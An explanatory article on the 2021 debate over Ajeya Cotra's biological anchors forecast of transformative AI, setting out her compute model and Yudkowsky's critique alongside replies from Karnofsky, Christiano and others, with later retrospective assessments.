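# The 2021 debate over AI timelines: Yudkowsky's critique of biological anchors and the replies

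## How the biological anchors report forecast transformative AI

The 2021 debate over AI timelines concerned a forecast of when very powerful AI would arrive, and whether facts about biology can support such a forecast. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the forecast by comparing the computation needed to train a powerful AI system with the computation that brains and evolution have used. She estimated a 50% chance that such AI would arrive by about 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, replied that the comparison provides almost no evidence about the date, and he expected a shorter wait. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the report. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had advised Cotra on it, defended it in part. He did not write an essay in reply, but argued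 his side in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, where Cotra and the researcher Carl Shulman also commented.

The main pieces appeared in this order:

- In September 2020 Cotra posted the report on the forum LessWrong under the title *Draft report on AI timelines*. She warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.
- In August 2021 Karnofsky published a summary for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes. Later that year he followed it with *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, which treats the report as a rough limit on how long the wait could be.
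- In December 2021 Yudkowsky published his essay, much of it an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky answered on 23 December in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.
- In February 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the exchange in *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten. By that July there were enough summaries and rebuttals for Will Aldred to compile *AI timelines by bio anchors*, a reading list of the whole dispute.

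### What Cotra was forecasting

Transformative AI is AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. In Daniel Filan's 2021 interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra tied this to economic growth, explaining that the world economy now doubles about every 25 years and that transformative AI would make it double every two and a half. Yudkowsky wrote instead about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. The two overlap a good deal but aren't the same. A system could transform the economy while lacking important abilities that human workers have, and a collection of specialised systems might do so without any of them being AGI.

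Open Philanthropy wanted a forecast to help it decide what to fund. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Cotra told Filan that if there was a good case for a date that early, the organisation would put more money into AI risk and could make bolder bets on which institutions and techniques would matter. If the earliest plausible date was 40 years off, slower work, such as programmes for high-school students, would look better.

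Cotra estimated when some project could afford the computation to train one model that would be transformative if people ran copies of it everywhere, and used that date as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. The report measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

Older forecasts in this tradition, which Cotra associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, estimated when a computer as powerful as a human brain would be cheap. She objected that hardware able to run a brain is of little use until someone has found the program to run on it. Training is the search for that program, and it takes far more computation than running the result.

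### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's report starts with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation the brain does. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second. If each firing counts as one to ten FLOP, the brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second.

Cotra then guessed how much computation a transformative model would need compared with the brain. It could be somewhat less capable than a person, which would reduce the computation by perhaps a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (she compared cameras with eyes), which would increase it by perhaps a factor of a hundred. Together, these adjustments imply a model using ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second" (a second of experience at human pace). By analogy with the neural networks of 2020, such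 a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

For most of the anchors, training cost then follows from a formula that Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, writes in this form:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The bracket gives the number of examples the model must learn from, which rises with the model's size. H is the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much subjective time must pass before one can tell which of two slightly different models is doing better. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a company.

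Cotra gives the example of training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as people do. The model is somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. It takes about an hour of play to show whether the model is learning well, so H is 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^10 examples. Multiplying the FLOP per subjective second by H and the number of examples gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which Cotra priced at $200 million in 2020. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a program that plays games.

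### The anchors and their weights

An anchor is a biological quantity used to guess how much computation training transformative AI needs. Cotra used six, and weighted each by her probability that it gives the true minimum computation needed with 2020 algorithms. She also assumed that better algorithms would lower each requirement over time, but only to a floor.

| Anchor | Biological basis | Median FLOP, 2020 | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest total saving |
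|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain size; feedback in seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | Brain size; bytes in the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain size; feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
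| Neural network, long horizon | Brain size; feedback in months or years | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these | Requirement above the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% | none | none |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold because machine learning systems need much more data than a child does. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned from roughly a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. She still found the anchor hard to believe, because companies could already afford training runs of nearly that size, and somebody would probably have done one if such runs produced transformative AI.

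Cotra adjusted all the anchors to account for existing systems that had not been transformative. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, had used about 10^23 FLOP, so she set the probability of any requirement below that level to zero. She gradually reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others barely changed.

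The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the total weight and differ only in horizon length, H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. The horizon might need to be long because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and present training methods are nowhere near that. Evolution seems to have produced this ability in humans over many generations, each lasting months or years, so a comparable search might also need months or years of experience per example. But a shorter horizon might be enough, because human graders can reward sensible steps long before the final outcome is known, long pieces of reasoning can be assembled from short ones, and some skills learned on small problems carry over to large ones. Cotra thought these techniques would probably shorten the horizon by a factor of a hundred or a thousand,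 so she gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized model and the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in human DNA, on the reasoning that evolution searched over compact genomes instead of whole brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. If they could, a program that learned new video games the way a person does would have cost only about $2 million, but no such program existed.

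To estimate the computation done over evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation per second in all nervous systems at a typical moment. Most of that computation happens in tiny animals. About 10^21 nematode worms, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second, together perform 10^25 FLOP per second, which brings the total to 10^41 FLOP. She saw reasons to think this was too high, since natural selection is inefficient, with larger populations than necessary and noisy signals of fitness, but she didn't lower it, partly to offset things she might have missed.

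The weights are judgement calls, and Cotra presented them that way. She put 80% on the long-horizon compute requirement, or a smaller one, being enough, but allowed that another person might reasonably say one third. She could also imagine someone defending 25% for "none of these", the case in which she assumed no transformative AI before 2100.

### When someone could pay for it

The other half of the model forecasts how much computation money will buy. It combines three factors to project growth in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If new algorithms halve that requirement, the same training computation provides twice as much effective compute.

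To estimate algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a measurement by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed the slower halving time in the table, two to three and a half years, because image recognition is a narrow task with a clear score that researchers can aim at directly, and nobody can yet do that for transformative AI.

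Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years until it reached a limit of 10^24.

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to grow fastest at first, doubling every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025. It would then double about every two years, reaching $100 billion by 2040. Eventually it would reach a cap of 1% of the largest national economy, a share she set by looking at the Manhattan and Apollo projects, and would then grow only as fast as that economy, at 3% a year. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes the relevant passages.

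Comparing the falling requirements with the rising budget gives the probability that someone can afford the training run by each year. With Cotra's best-guess inputs, this is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, passing 10% in about 2031 and 50% in about 2052. Her overall view at the time was similar. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled it as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

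### A simplified version of the calculation

A rough calculation reproduces most of the result. OpenAI used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3. Suppose a transformative model needs 10^35 FLOP, a round number close to the medium-horizon anchor. That is 10^12 times as much. According to Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. The number of years t then satisfies 3.6^t = 10^12, so t = 12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 12 / 0.556, or about 22 years. Counting from 2020, that gives 2042.

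Cotra's median is a decade later, mostly because growth in her model slows down. She assumes that a project in 2040 can spend $100 billion and that the price of compute will have halved eight times since 2020, which buys about 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Under the medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms can cut the compute needed by at most a factor of a thousand. They reach that limit by 2040, so the run is worth about 2.6 × 10^33 FLOP in effective compute, still about forty times less than the 10^35 needed. Spending also reaches its ceiling within a few years. After that, only cheaper hardware adds compute, and a tenfold increase takes more than eight years. The 10^35 run therefore becomes affordable only in the late 2040s.

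The weights push the date back further. A quarter of the probability is on the long-horizon and evolution anchors, at 10^38 FLOP and above, and the 10% on "none of these" adds nothing to the total this century. The total can therefore reach 50% only once the six anchors have contributed 50 of their 90 percentage points.

The model's median depends heavily on the spending forecast. Hadshar ran the model with numbers from a 2022 tournament, in which forecasters with strong track records expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years. The median moved to about 2090, although these forecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms. Slower spending growth was the largest single cause of the shift.

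### What the model left out

Cotra's model estimates when the computation needed for one route to transformative AI would become affordable, assuming that prices, budgets and algorithms all continue on a business-as-usual path. She wrote that it was "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI". She thought its probabilities were likely to be too high for a year as close as 2025, since data, testing or regulation could delay a project that already had the chips, and too low for 2075, because by then somebody would probably have found another route. She didn't model either effect, but judged that they roughly cancelled and treated the output as a central estimate. Some of her technical advisers thought it too conservative.

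Her confidence in the inputs also varied. She called the hardware prices the figures most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had neither interviewed chip experts nor read the industry's own forecasts. But of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She expected many readers to disagree with her adjustment to the 16-month figure, and she published the spreadsheet so that they could enter their own.

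## Whether the brain's computing power says when AGI will arrive

Yudkowsky's objection would stand even if every number in Cotra's spreadsheet were right. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that the date of AGI depends on three factors:

- how much computing power is available each year
- how much researchers know each year about cognition and algorithms
- how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of that knowledge

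Forecasters can graph the available computing power, which has risen steadily for decades. Yudkowsky knew of no sensible way to graph knowledge, and he thought people knew almost nothing about how much hardware AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. Somebody builds AGI when the rising line for available hardware meets the line for required hardware, which falls as knowledge grows. Yudkowsky was sure the lines would meet, because knowledge rarely goes backwards, but nobody can work out the date without the line for required hardware.

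Yudkowsky illustrated his objection with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is true, the smartest people have an IQ of 190, and somebody estimates that destroying the world now takes an IQ of 200. The danger would then begin in fifteen years. But the 200 is an unsupported guess, so the fifteen-year forecast is also unsupported, and averaging several such guesses doesn't help. He thought the brain comparison produced the same kind of number.

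*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay that takes Yudkowsky's side, illustrates the point with rough estimation. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five. But if one of the guesses is unrelated to the truth, the answer will be too.

A decent reply is that fast growth in computing makes large errors tolerable. Cotra's anchors span thirteen powers of ten. At the yearly growth she expected, effective compute would cross that range in about 23 years, and an error of a factor of a thousand would move the date by only five or six years. But this reply holds only if the compute AGI actually requires lies inside the range, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to think it did.

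Shulman, commenting under the essay, gave a different defence of the focus on hardware. He argued that computing power was the biggest source of change and deserved the most careful modelling, because it had grown by many powers of ten while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. Another commenter objected that labour determines how fast knowledge grows, so knowledge keeps accumulating even when the number of researchers stays flat.

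*Open Thread 422*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, relays a later criticism of the hardware requirement from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra based her adjustment for the inefficiency of human designs on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, yet the resulting estimate is supposed to describe what 2020 algorithms need. Her formula for the number of training examples did come from the methods of the time, so the criticism applies to the size of the model and not to the whole calculation.

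### The 20-watt analogy

Yudkowsky argued that forecasting AGI from the brain's computation fails for the same reason as forecasting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks AGI was due when computers could first draw 20 watts. People know that a brain spends its energy pumping ions in and out of neurons while a chip spends it switching transistors, so they can see that the two totals needn't be close. He thought comparing computation seemed reasonable only because people don't know how the brain uses it or how the first AGI will. He argued that someone who learned the details of both would find differences just as large, and that people who can predict they would then drop the comparison should drop it now.

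Yudkowsky also thought that the brain uses far more computation than intelligence requires. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain must do in parallel what a fast chip can do sequentially. Parallel steps can always be run in sequence, but the reverse is often impossible. The brain also uses roughly half a million times the thermodynamic minimum of energy, he said, and he doubted that evolution had done much better with its software. One commenter replied that biology is much more energy-efficient than this suggests. Another answered that energy efficiency doesn't show computational efficiency. Even if a mind could in principle run on far less computation than a brain uses, that doesn't establish how much the first builders will need, and Yudkowsky himself said they might use either more or less hardware than a brain.

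Karnofsky responded to the analogy in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that a forecast based on power would interest him if there were a measure that excluded wasted power and if AI improved systematically as it used more. AI would also have to be just coming within a few powers of ten of the brain's power consumption as it began to succeed at vision and speech, and to have shown insect-like abilities at around an insect's consumption. The last condition was that no better measure existed. Karnofsky thought computation was a better measure, because extra power would mainly be used to do more of it. He also thought scientists were more likely to match the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency in using power.

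This seems a good answer to the charge that the two comparisons are equivalent. AI improves as its developers use more computation, and in a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that the improvement since 2020 had come from compute. But it doesn't follow that AI becomes transformative at around the brain's level of computation. Of Karnofsky's conditions, the one about insects is the most relevant to that claim, and he offered it as an impression rather than a measurement.

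### Whether researchers would find a cheaper route

Yudkowsky expected somebody to find a cheaper way to build AGI than the one whose cost Cotra had estimated, because researchers want results soon and look for alternatives to expensive methods. If AGI came in 2040, he wrote, its makers would be using computation in some other way than doing ten trillion rounds of training on a 300-trillion-parameter network with somewhat better algorithms.

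Yudkowsky's example was an estimate he had seen in about 2006, which said AGI would take around 10^43 operations, enough to repeat the evolution of the brain. He had dismissed it as far too high. He expected something better than blind evolution to turn up, though he didn't know that gradient descent (training a network through many small corrections that reduce its error) would become the standard method. He estimated that gradient descent cut the requirement by a factor of 10^10. He suggested that anyone who insisted on using biology should imagine the requirement falling over time from the computation used by all of evolution towards the amount needed to run one brain, and should expect it to fall further.

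Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, replied in the comments that Cotra's framework already does this, since it spreads probability over both ends of that range and lowers the requirement each year. He added that users can change the anchors if they are bad. He had discarded all six and entered his own probabilities for how much computation would be needed, with biology as only one influence on them. He thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 algorithms. He wanted some distribution over dates because people have to make decisions such as whether to go to graduate school.

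Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher who defended Yudkowsky in the same thread, answered that new inputs don't meet the objection. He argued that nobody knows how computation turns into AGI, and that anyone who did would know how to build it, by which point AGI would be very close. In a comment under Karnofsky's reply, Shimi described evolution and human research as two paths through a huge space of possible designs. He said the length of one path can't be used to estimate the length of the other unless somebody shows that they are connected. A commenter said that they plainly are, since AI researchers borrow ideas from the brain. Shimi thought that borrowing from a finished brain was still nothing like evolving one.

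Shimi's argument is slightly too strong, because people can sometimes set an upper limit on the resources needed to make something before they know the best way to make it. But he was right that Kokotajlo's repair keeps the arithmetic and drops most of the biology. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* similarly observes that the main improvement in Kokotajlo's later forecasting was to replace the anchors with his own estimates, and that estimating the requirement is the hard part.

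In his reply, Karnofsky doubted that a new approach was so likely. He wrote that deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and that neural networks had been serious contenders throughout the field's history. Approaches may have changed more often before 2012 because none was making much progress. He accepted that a dramatically new method might appear by the time transformative AI did, but he didn't confidently expect one to dominate by 2040.

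### Bounding and pinpointing

Karnofsky's main complaint was that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption Cotra didn't make. In a passage Karnofsky quotes at length, Cotra argues that by the time the route she highlights is affordable, somebody may plausibly have built transformative AI by that route "or any cheaper route". A new paradigm would then bring the date forward, and her calculated date would remain a rough upper limit.

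Karnofsky had already agreed that transformative AI almost certainly won't be built in the way the model assumes. He contrasted the model with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature in order to pinpoint a value. Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so he used it to judge which probabilities would be hard to defend:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Estimates he could sympathise with |
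|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two thirds | one third to 90% |

Cotra projected that by 2060 a project could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks where even a single attempt takes a huge amount of computation, and that by 2100 it could afford even the amount of computation in the evolution anchor. Karnofsky said he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60% or 65%, but here he lowered it to 50% because he thought the burden of proof lay with those predicting something so dramatic.

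Interpreting the estimate as a bound answers much of Yudkowsky's essay, but not all of it. Cotra had treated her output as a central estimate, so Yudkowsky could fairly attack 2050 as a median. And the bound holds only if the compute-intensive approach would work.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, explained in the comments why that matters more for some anchors than for others. If human algorithms are at least as good as evolution's, evolution's total computation is a natural upper limit on what AGI would need. But Cotra put most of her weight on the neural network anchors, which assume 2020 training methods, and those methods might stop producing better results long before a network reached the size of a brain. The researcher Mark Xu thought new algorithms would replace old ones as they stopped producing gains, keeping overall progress smooth. Kosoy saw no reason why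 the next algorithm should follow the same relation between computation and performance.

Training data might also run short. A commenter under Karnofsky's reply pointed out that GPT-3 could learn from a vast supply of existing text, but many harder tasks have no such supply. Another commenter thought money would solve this, because a company that spends $10 billion on computation could spend another $1 billion to have 2,000 professionals build the training material, at $100,000 a year each for five years. The first commenter replied that such data is easy to buy for tasks like translation, but that the tasks that would transform the economy are much harder to set up.

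Yudkowsky thought it "probably false" that the architecture could reach human intelligence at all, while Karnofsky thought something close to it probably could, with decades of further innovation. Yudkowsky gave this question only a few paragraphs, though whether Cotra's date is any sort of limit depends on the answer.

### The soft-upper-bound dilemma

A soft upper bound is a date by which AGI will probably, but not certainly, arrive. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy notices a tension between two of Yudkowsky's claims. He denies that 2050 is a soft upper bound, since the method might not work, but he also calls 2050 predictably too late, since researchers will find a method that needs less computation. If the method works with roughly the estimated amount of computation, 2050 is a soft upper bound and probably too late. If it needs much more computation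 or fails altogether, 2050 is neither a soft upper bound nor predictably too late.

Yudkowsky admitted that there was "some justice" in this and revised his position into two separate claims: the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive, and his own view of AI implies an earlier date.

The revised position is consistent, because a person can accept a year as a soft upper bound without thinking that the method used to pick it was informative. Suppose somebody draws the year 2050 out of a hat. A person who expects AGI by 2035 will think that 2050 is probably too late, and so must accept it as a soft upper bound by the definition above, even if they think the draw carried no information.

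After this concession, his argument that AGI could be reached with less computing power no longer shows by itself that Cotra's date is too late, because it assumes that her route would work with about as much computing power as she estimated. If no amount of computing power would make her route work, AGI has to wait for a discovery, which might come in 2035 or in 2070. Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten offers a way to rebuild the argument. Either deep learning leads to AGI early, or researchers have until the 2050s to find something better and probably do. The second possibility depends on how quickly new paradigms arrive, and Yudkowsky said he knew far less about this than about whether better methods exist.

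Yudkowsky didn't derive his own view of when AGI will arrive from any argument he set out. He declined to name a median year, though he acknowledged that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. In his 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander could cite only an even-odds bet on 2030 that Yudkowsky had made, not entirely seriously, with the economist Bryan Caplan.

### Whether self-doubt should lengthen timelines

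Another character in the dialogue, Humbali, argues that Yudkowsky should move his estimate towards 2050 simply because he might be wrong. Humbali reasons that Yudkowsky's probability distribution has lower entropy, meaning it is less spread out, because it puts more probability on the years before 2050 than Open Philanthropy's does. In Humbali's view, admitting the possibility of error means spreading the probability out, which makes the median later.

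Yudkowsky replied with a distribution that is more spread out still. Humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so a very ignorant forecaster might put the median another 50,000 years away. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of AGI within 1,000 years is then

1 − (1/2)^(1,000/50,000) = 1 − 0.5^0.02 ≈ 1.4%

This forecaster is almost 99% sure that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that this sounds overconfident, although by the measure he uses, it is less confident than Humbali's own forecast.

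No probability distribution over AGI's arrival year is the most uncertain one, because the future has no last year. Spreading probability evenly over n years gives an entropy of log n, which keeps growing as n does. Humbali then falls back on the claim that a median about 30 years away is as uncertain as anyone could realistically be, which makes his own opinion the standard for everyone else's.

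Adele Lopez and other commenters on the essay answered more generally that a probability distribution already includes one's doubts, so it shouldn't move without new evidence. Someone who finds a mistake in their reasoning should undo the change it caused and move back towards their prior, the view they held before. That prior might favor long or short timelines. If everyone had started out expecting AGI in five years, doubts about a clever argument for 2050 would shorten their timelines. Another commenter showed that Humbali's argument fails even if doubt should raise a forecast's entropy, because moving some of the probability that Cotra's forecast concentrates around 2050 to the years just ahead raises the entropy and makes the median earlier.

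Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy didn't argue like Humbali. Karnofsky confirmed this, writing that the report gives people who hold short timelines on unrelated grounds no positive reason to change their minds. His burden-of-proof adjustment is a little like Humbali's argument in that it always pushes the date later, but he presented it as a judgement about this topic, not as something doubt in general requires.

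### How Yudkowsky's technical expectations turned out

Yudkowsky "mostly" suspected that the exact GPT design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Nobody has published that exact experiment, because developers changed the design and the training as they scaled up. But his expectation looks wrong as a guide to what more computation would achieve. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander found that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used for it, had mostly held. He cited tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which models were completing tasks that take people hours by early 2026. Part of that progress came from methods that the GPT-3 design lacked, so it doesn't show how much that design would have improved with more computation alone.

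He was also wrong about mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a network into parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of input. He didn't expect it to go anywhere, and joked that he wouldn't have mentioned it otherwise, but it has become a standard design. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each word or word fragment. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025 also use the technique. This mistake helps his larger argument, because he had brought up the technique to illustrate how researchers might avoid training and running one enormous network in full, and they did. But he counted it as part of deep learning, and a way to run the same kind of network with less computation is roughly what Cotra meant by algorithmic progress.

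Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm only if AGI took until about 2040. By then, he thought, somebody would have found a more efficient approach than gradient descent on huge networks. If AGI came sooner, he thought it might well use something close to existing technology. Nobody can check the 2040 case yet, but people already disagree about whether reasoning models have begun such a shift. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results) to work through a problem at length before answering. The models get better results when they use more computation on each question, which is called test-time compute.

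Alexander thinks this falls short of what Yudkowsky predicted. He calls it a "kink" in the trend, probably too small to matter in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Developers used to improve a model mainly by making it bigger, and now they can also have it reason for longer before answering. The essay estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. It credits test-time compute with much of the recent speed-up. Those figures come from a chatbot's answer, so they are weak evidence. A commenter on the essay thought test-time compute had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but expected the gains to run out because long reasoning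 soon costs more than hiring a person.

Yudkowsky's own examples favour Alexander. He listed past shifts from hand-written search programs to statistical methods without a huge training phase, and then to large networks trained by gradient descent. A reasoning model is still one of these networks. But Yudkowsky also wrote that quite a small shift would spoil Cotra's calculation, if it reduced the computing needed faster than the halving every two years or so that she assumed. By that standard, whether reasoning models count as a new kind of method matters less than how much computing they save, which the two sides haven't settled.

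Alexander thinks the first half of the either-or argument came true: deep learning is paying off early, before any new paradigm was needed. No one had built AGI when he wrote this, so he was judging by how much closer it looked in 2026 than Cotra's model had implied.

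## Whether past forecasts and algorithmic progress discredit the method

Much of Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* concerns earlier forecasts that relied on biology. His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, to estimate that the whole brain does about 10^13 operations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by about 2010. Yudkowsky treats this as a forecast of strong AI, an older name for AGI, in about 2010. The hardware arrived in 2008, but it did not lead to strong AI.

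Yudkowsky also cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who estimated in 2001 that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Yudkowsky added a forecast of his own after Luke Muehlhauser read a draft of the essay and raised it. In 1999, as a teenager, he had written that 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humans.

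### What Moravec predicted

Christiano thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. He found a passage in which Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Christiano took this to mean that AI would transform the world at some point between those dates, with wide error bars. Other commenters went back to Moravec's 1988 book. One found a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, and another found a passage in which Moravec expects machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, after the early date had come to look less likely, but the 2028 date was already in the 1988 book.

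If Moravec meant 2028 or 2030, his forecast hasn't failed, and Yudkowsky's main example is a poor one. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky wrote that even a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 compares well with most people's belief that such AI was nowhere close. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, the range he thought Yudkowsky's essay implied, the forecast will look better still.

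A good predicted date doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was good. Moravec left out training, which takes the most computation in Cotra's model. Yudkowsky defended the omission because in 1988 a programmer simply wrote a chess program and ran it, and nobody knew that AI would later need a separate training phase using millions of times as much computation as a single run. He wanted readers to conclude that Cotra could be missing something equally large.

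Yudkowsky's history also does not fit well with his claim that Cotra's date was too late. Alexander pointed out in his 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten that Moravec's mistake was to expect AI too soon. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character observes that Yudkowsky's argument about methods that need less computation, if he had made it in 1988, would have implied that Moravec should expect AGI even before 2010. Yudkowsky admitted that he gave this criticism some weight. He said he had talked that way as a child, and he once wore a T-shirt spray-painted "Singularity 2005".

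Christiano objected more broadly that Yudkowsky hadn't compared the method with any alternative. He argued that someone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should name another that people could have used at the time and show that it did better. Christiano thought forecasts resembling Cotra's had done fairly well by that standard, and that Moravec's view was more reasonable than the one Yudkowsky held ten years later. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that good forecasters often can't spell out their methods, but their criticisms are still useful. Christiano accepted this, but said that "never works" is a claim about a method's track record and needs evidence from that record.

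### Platt's law

Yudkowsky also invoked Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's half-joking rule that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050, which was also about thirty years away. Yudkowsky suggested that thirty years is what sounds reasonable to forecasters, and that a model with enough adjustable inputs will end up giving that figure.

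Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, tested Platt's law on past predictions compiled by the research group AI Impacts. He drew its thirty-year line on a chart of them and thought it fitted well enough for a half-joking rule. Karnofsky disagreed. He expected a real trend line to be some way from Platt's and to put a 2020 forecast more than thirty years out. Barnett then ran a regression and, Astral Codex Ten reports, conceded the point. When he removed every prediction of a date after 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years away.

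Forecasters have tended to say "a few decades", which is a much weaker rule than Platt's. Moravec and Kurzweil each named a date that was then 22 years away (2010 and 2023), and Cotra's model gave one 32 years away. Karnofsky added that people who read the report came to different estimates. His own median was 40 years away, and some readers he knew had arrived at 15 or less.

Even if Platt's law held perfectly, it wouldn't prove Yudkowsky's claim that Cotra's forecast was too late, because a thirty-year forecast can miss in either direction. If AGI arrives in 2030, the thirty-year forecasts made before 2000 were too early, those made in 2000 were right, and Cotra's was too late. The law is a reason to suspect that habit influenced her inputs, and Kokotajlo read it that way. Shimi thought Yudkowsky's argument would be just as strong without it.

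### Testing the model on Go and chess

Yudkowsky proposed a more direct test of Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years. He argued that if this had been true in the past, someone using old methods and a modest amount of extra computation should have been able to match newer systems.

His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached professional strength at Go in about 2016. Ten years of progress separate it from the methods of 2006, so the computation needed with 2006 methods would be:

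- 2^(10/3), or about 10 times AlphaGo's, if the requirement halves every three years
- 2^(10/2.5), or 16 times, if it halves every two and a half
- 2^(10/2), or 32 times, if it halves every two

Yudkowsky used a factor of 8 to 16, which is three or four halvings, and a factor of about 50 for the whole period from 2006 to 2021. He thought these figures were absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers. More computation wouldn't have helped them much. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models, since nobody had a standard way to put the same effort into one large model and get a better result.

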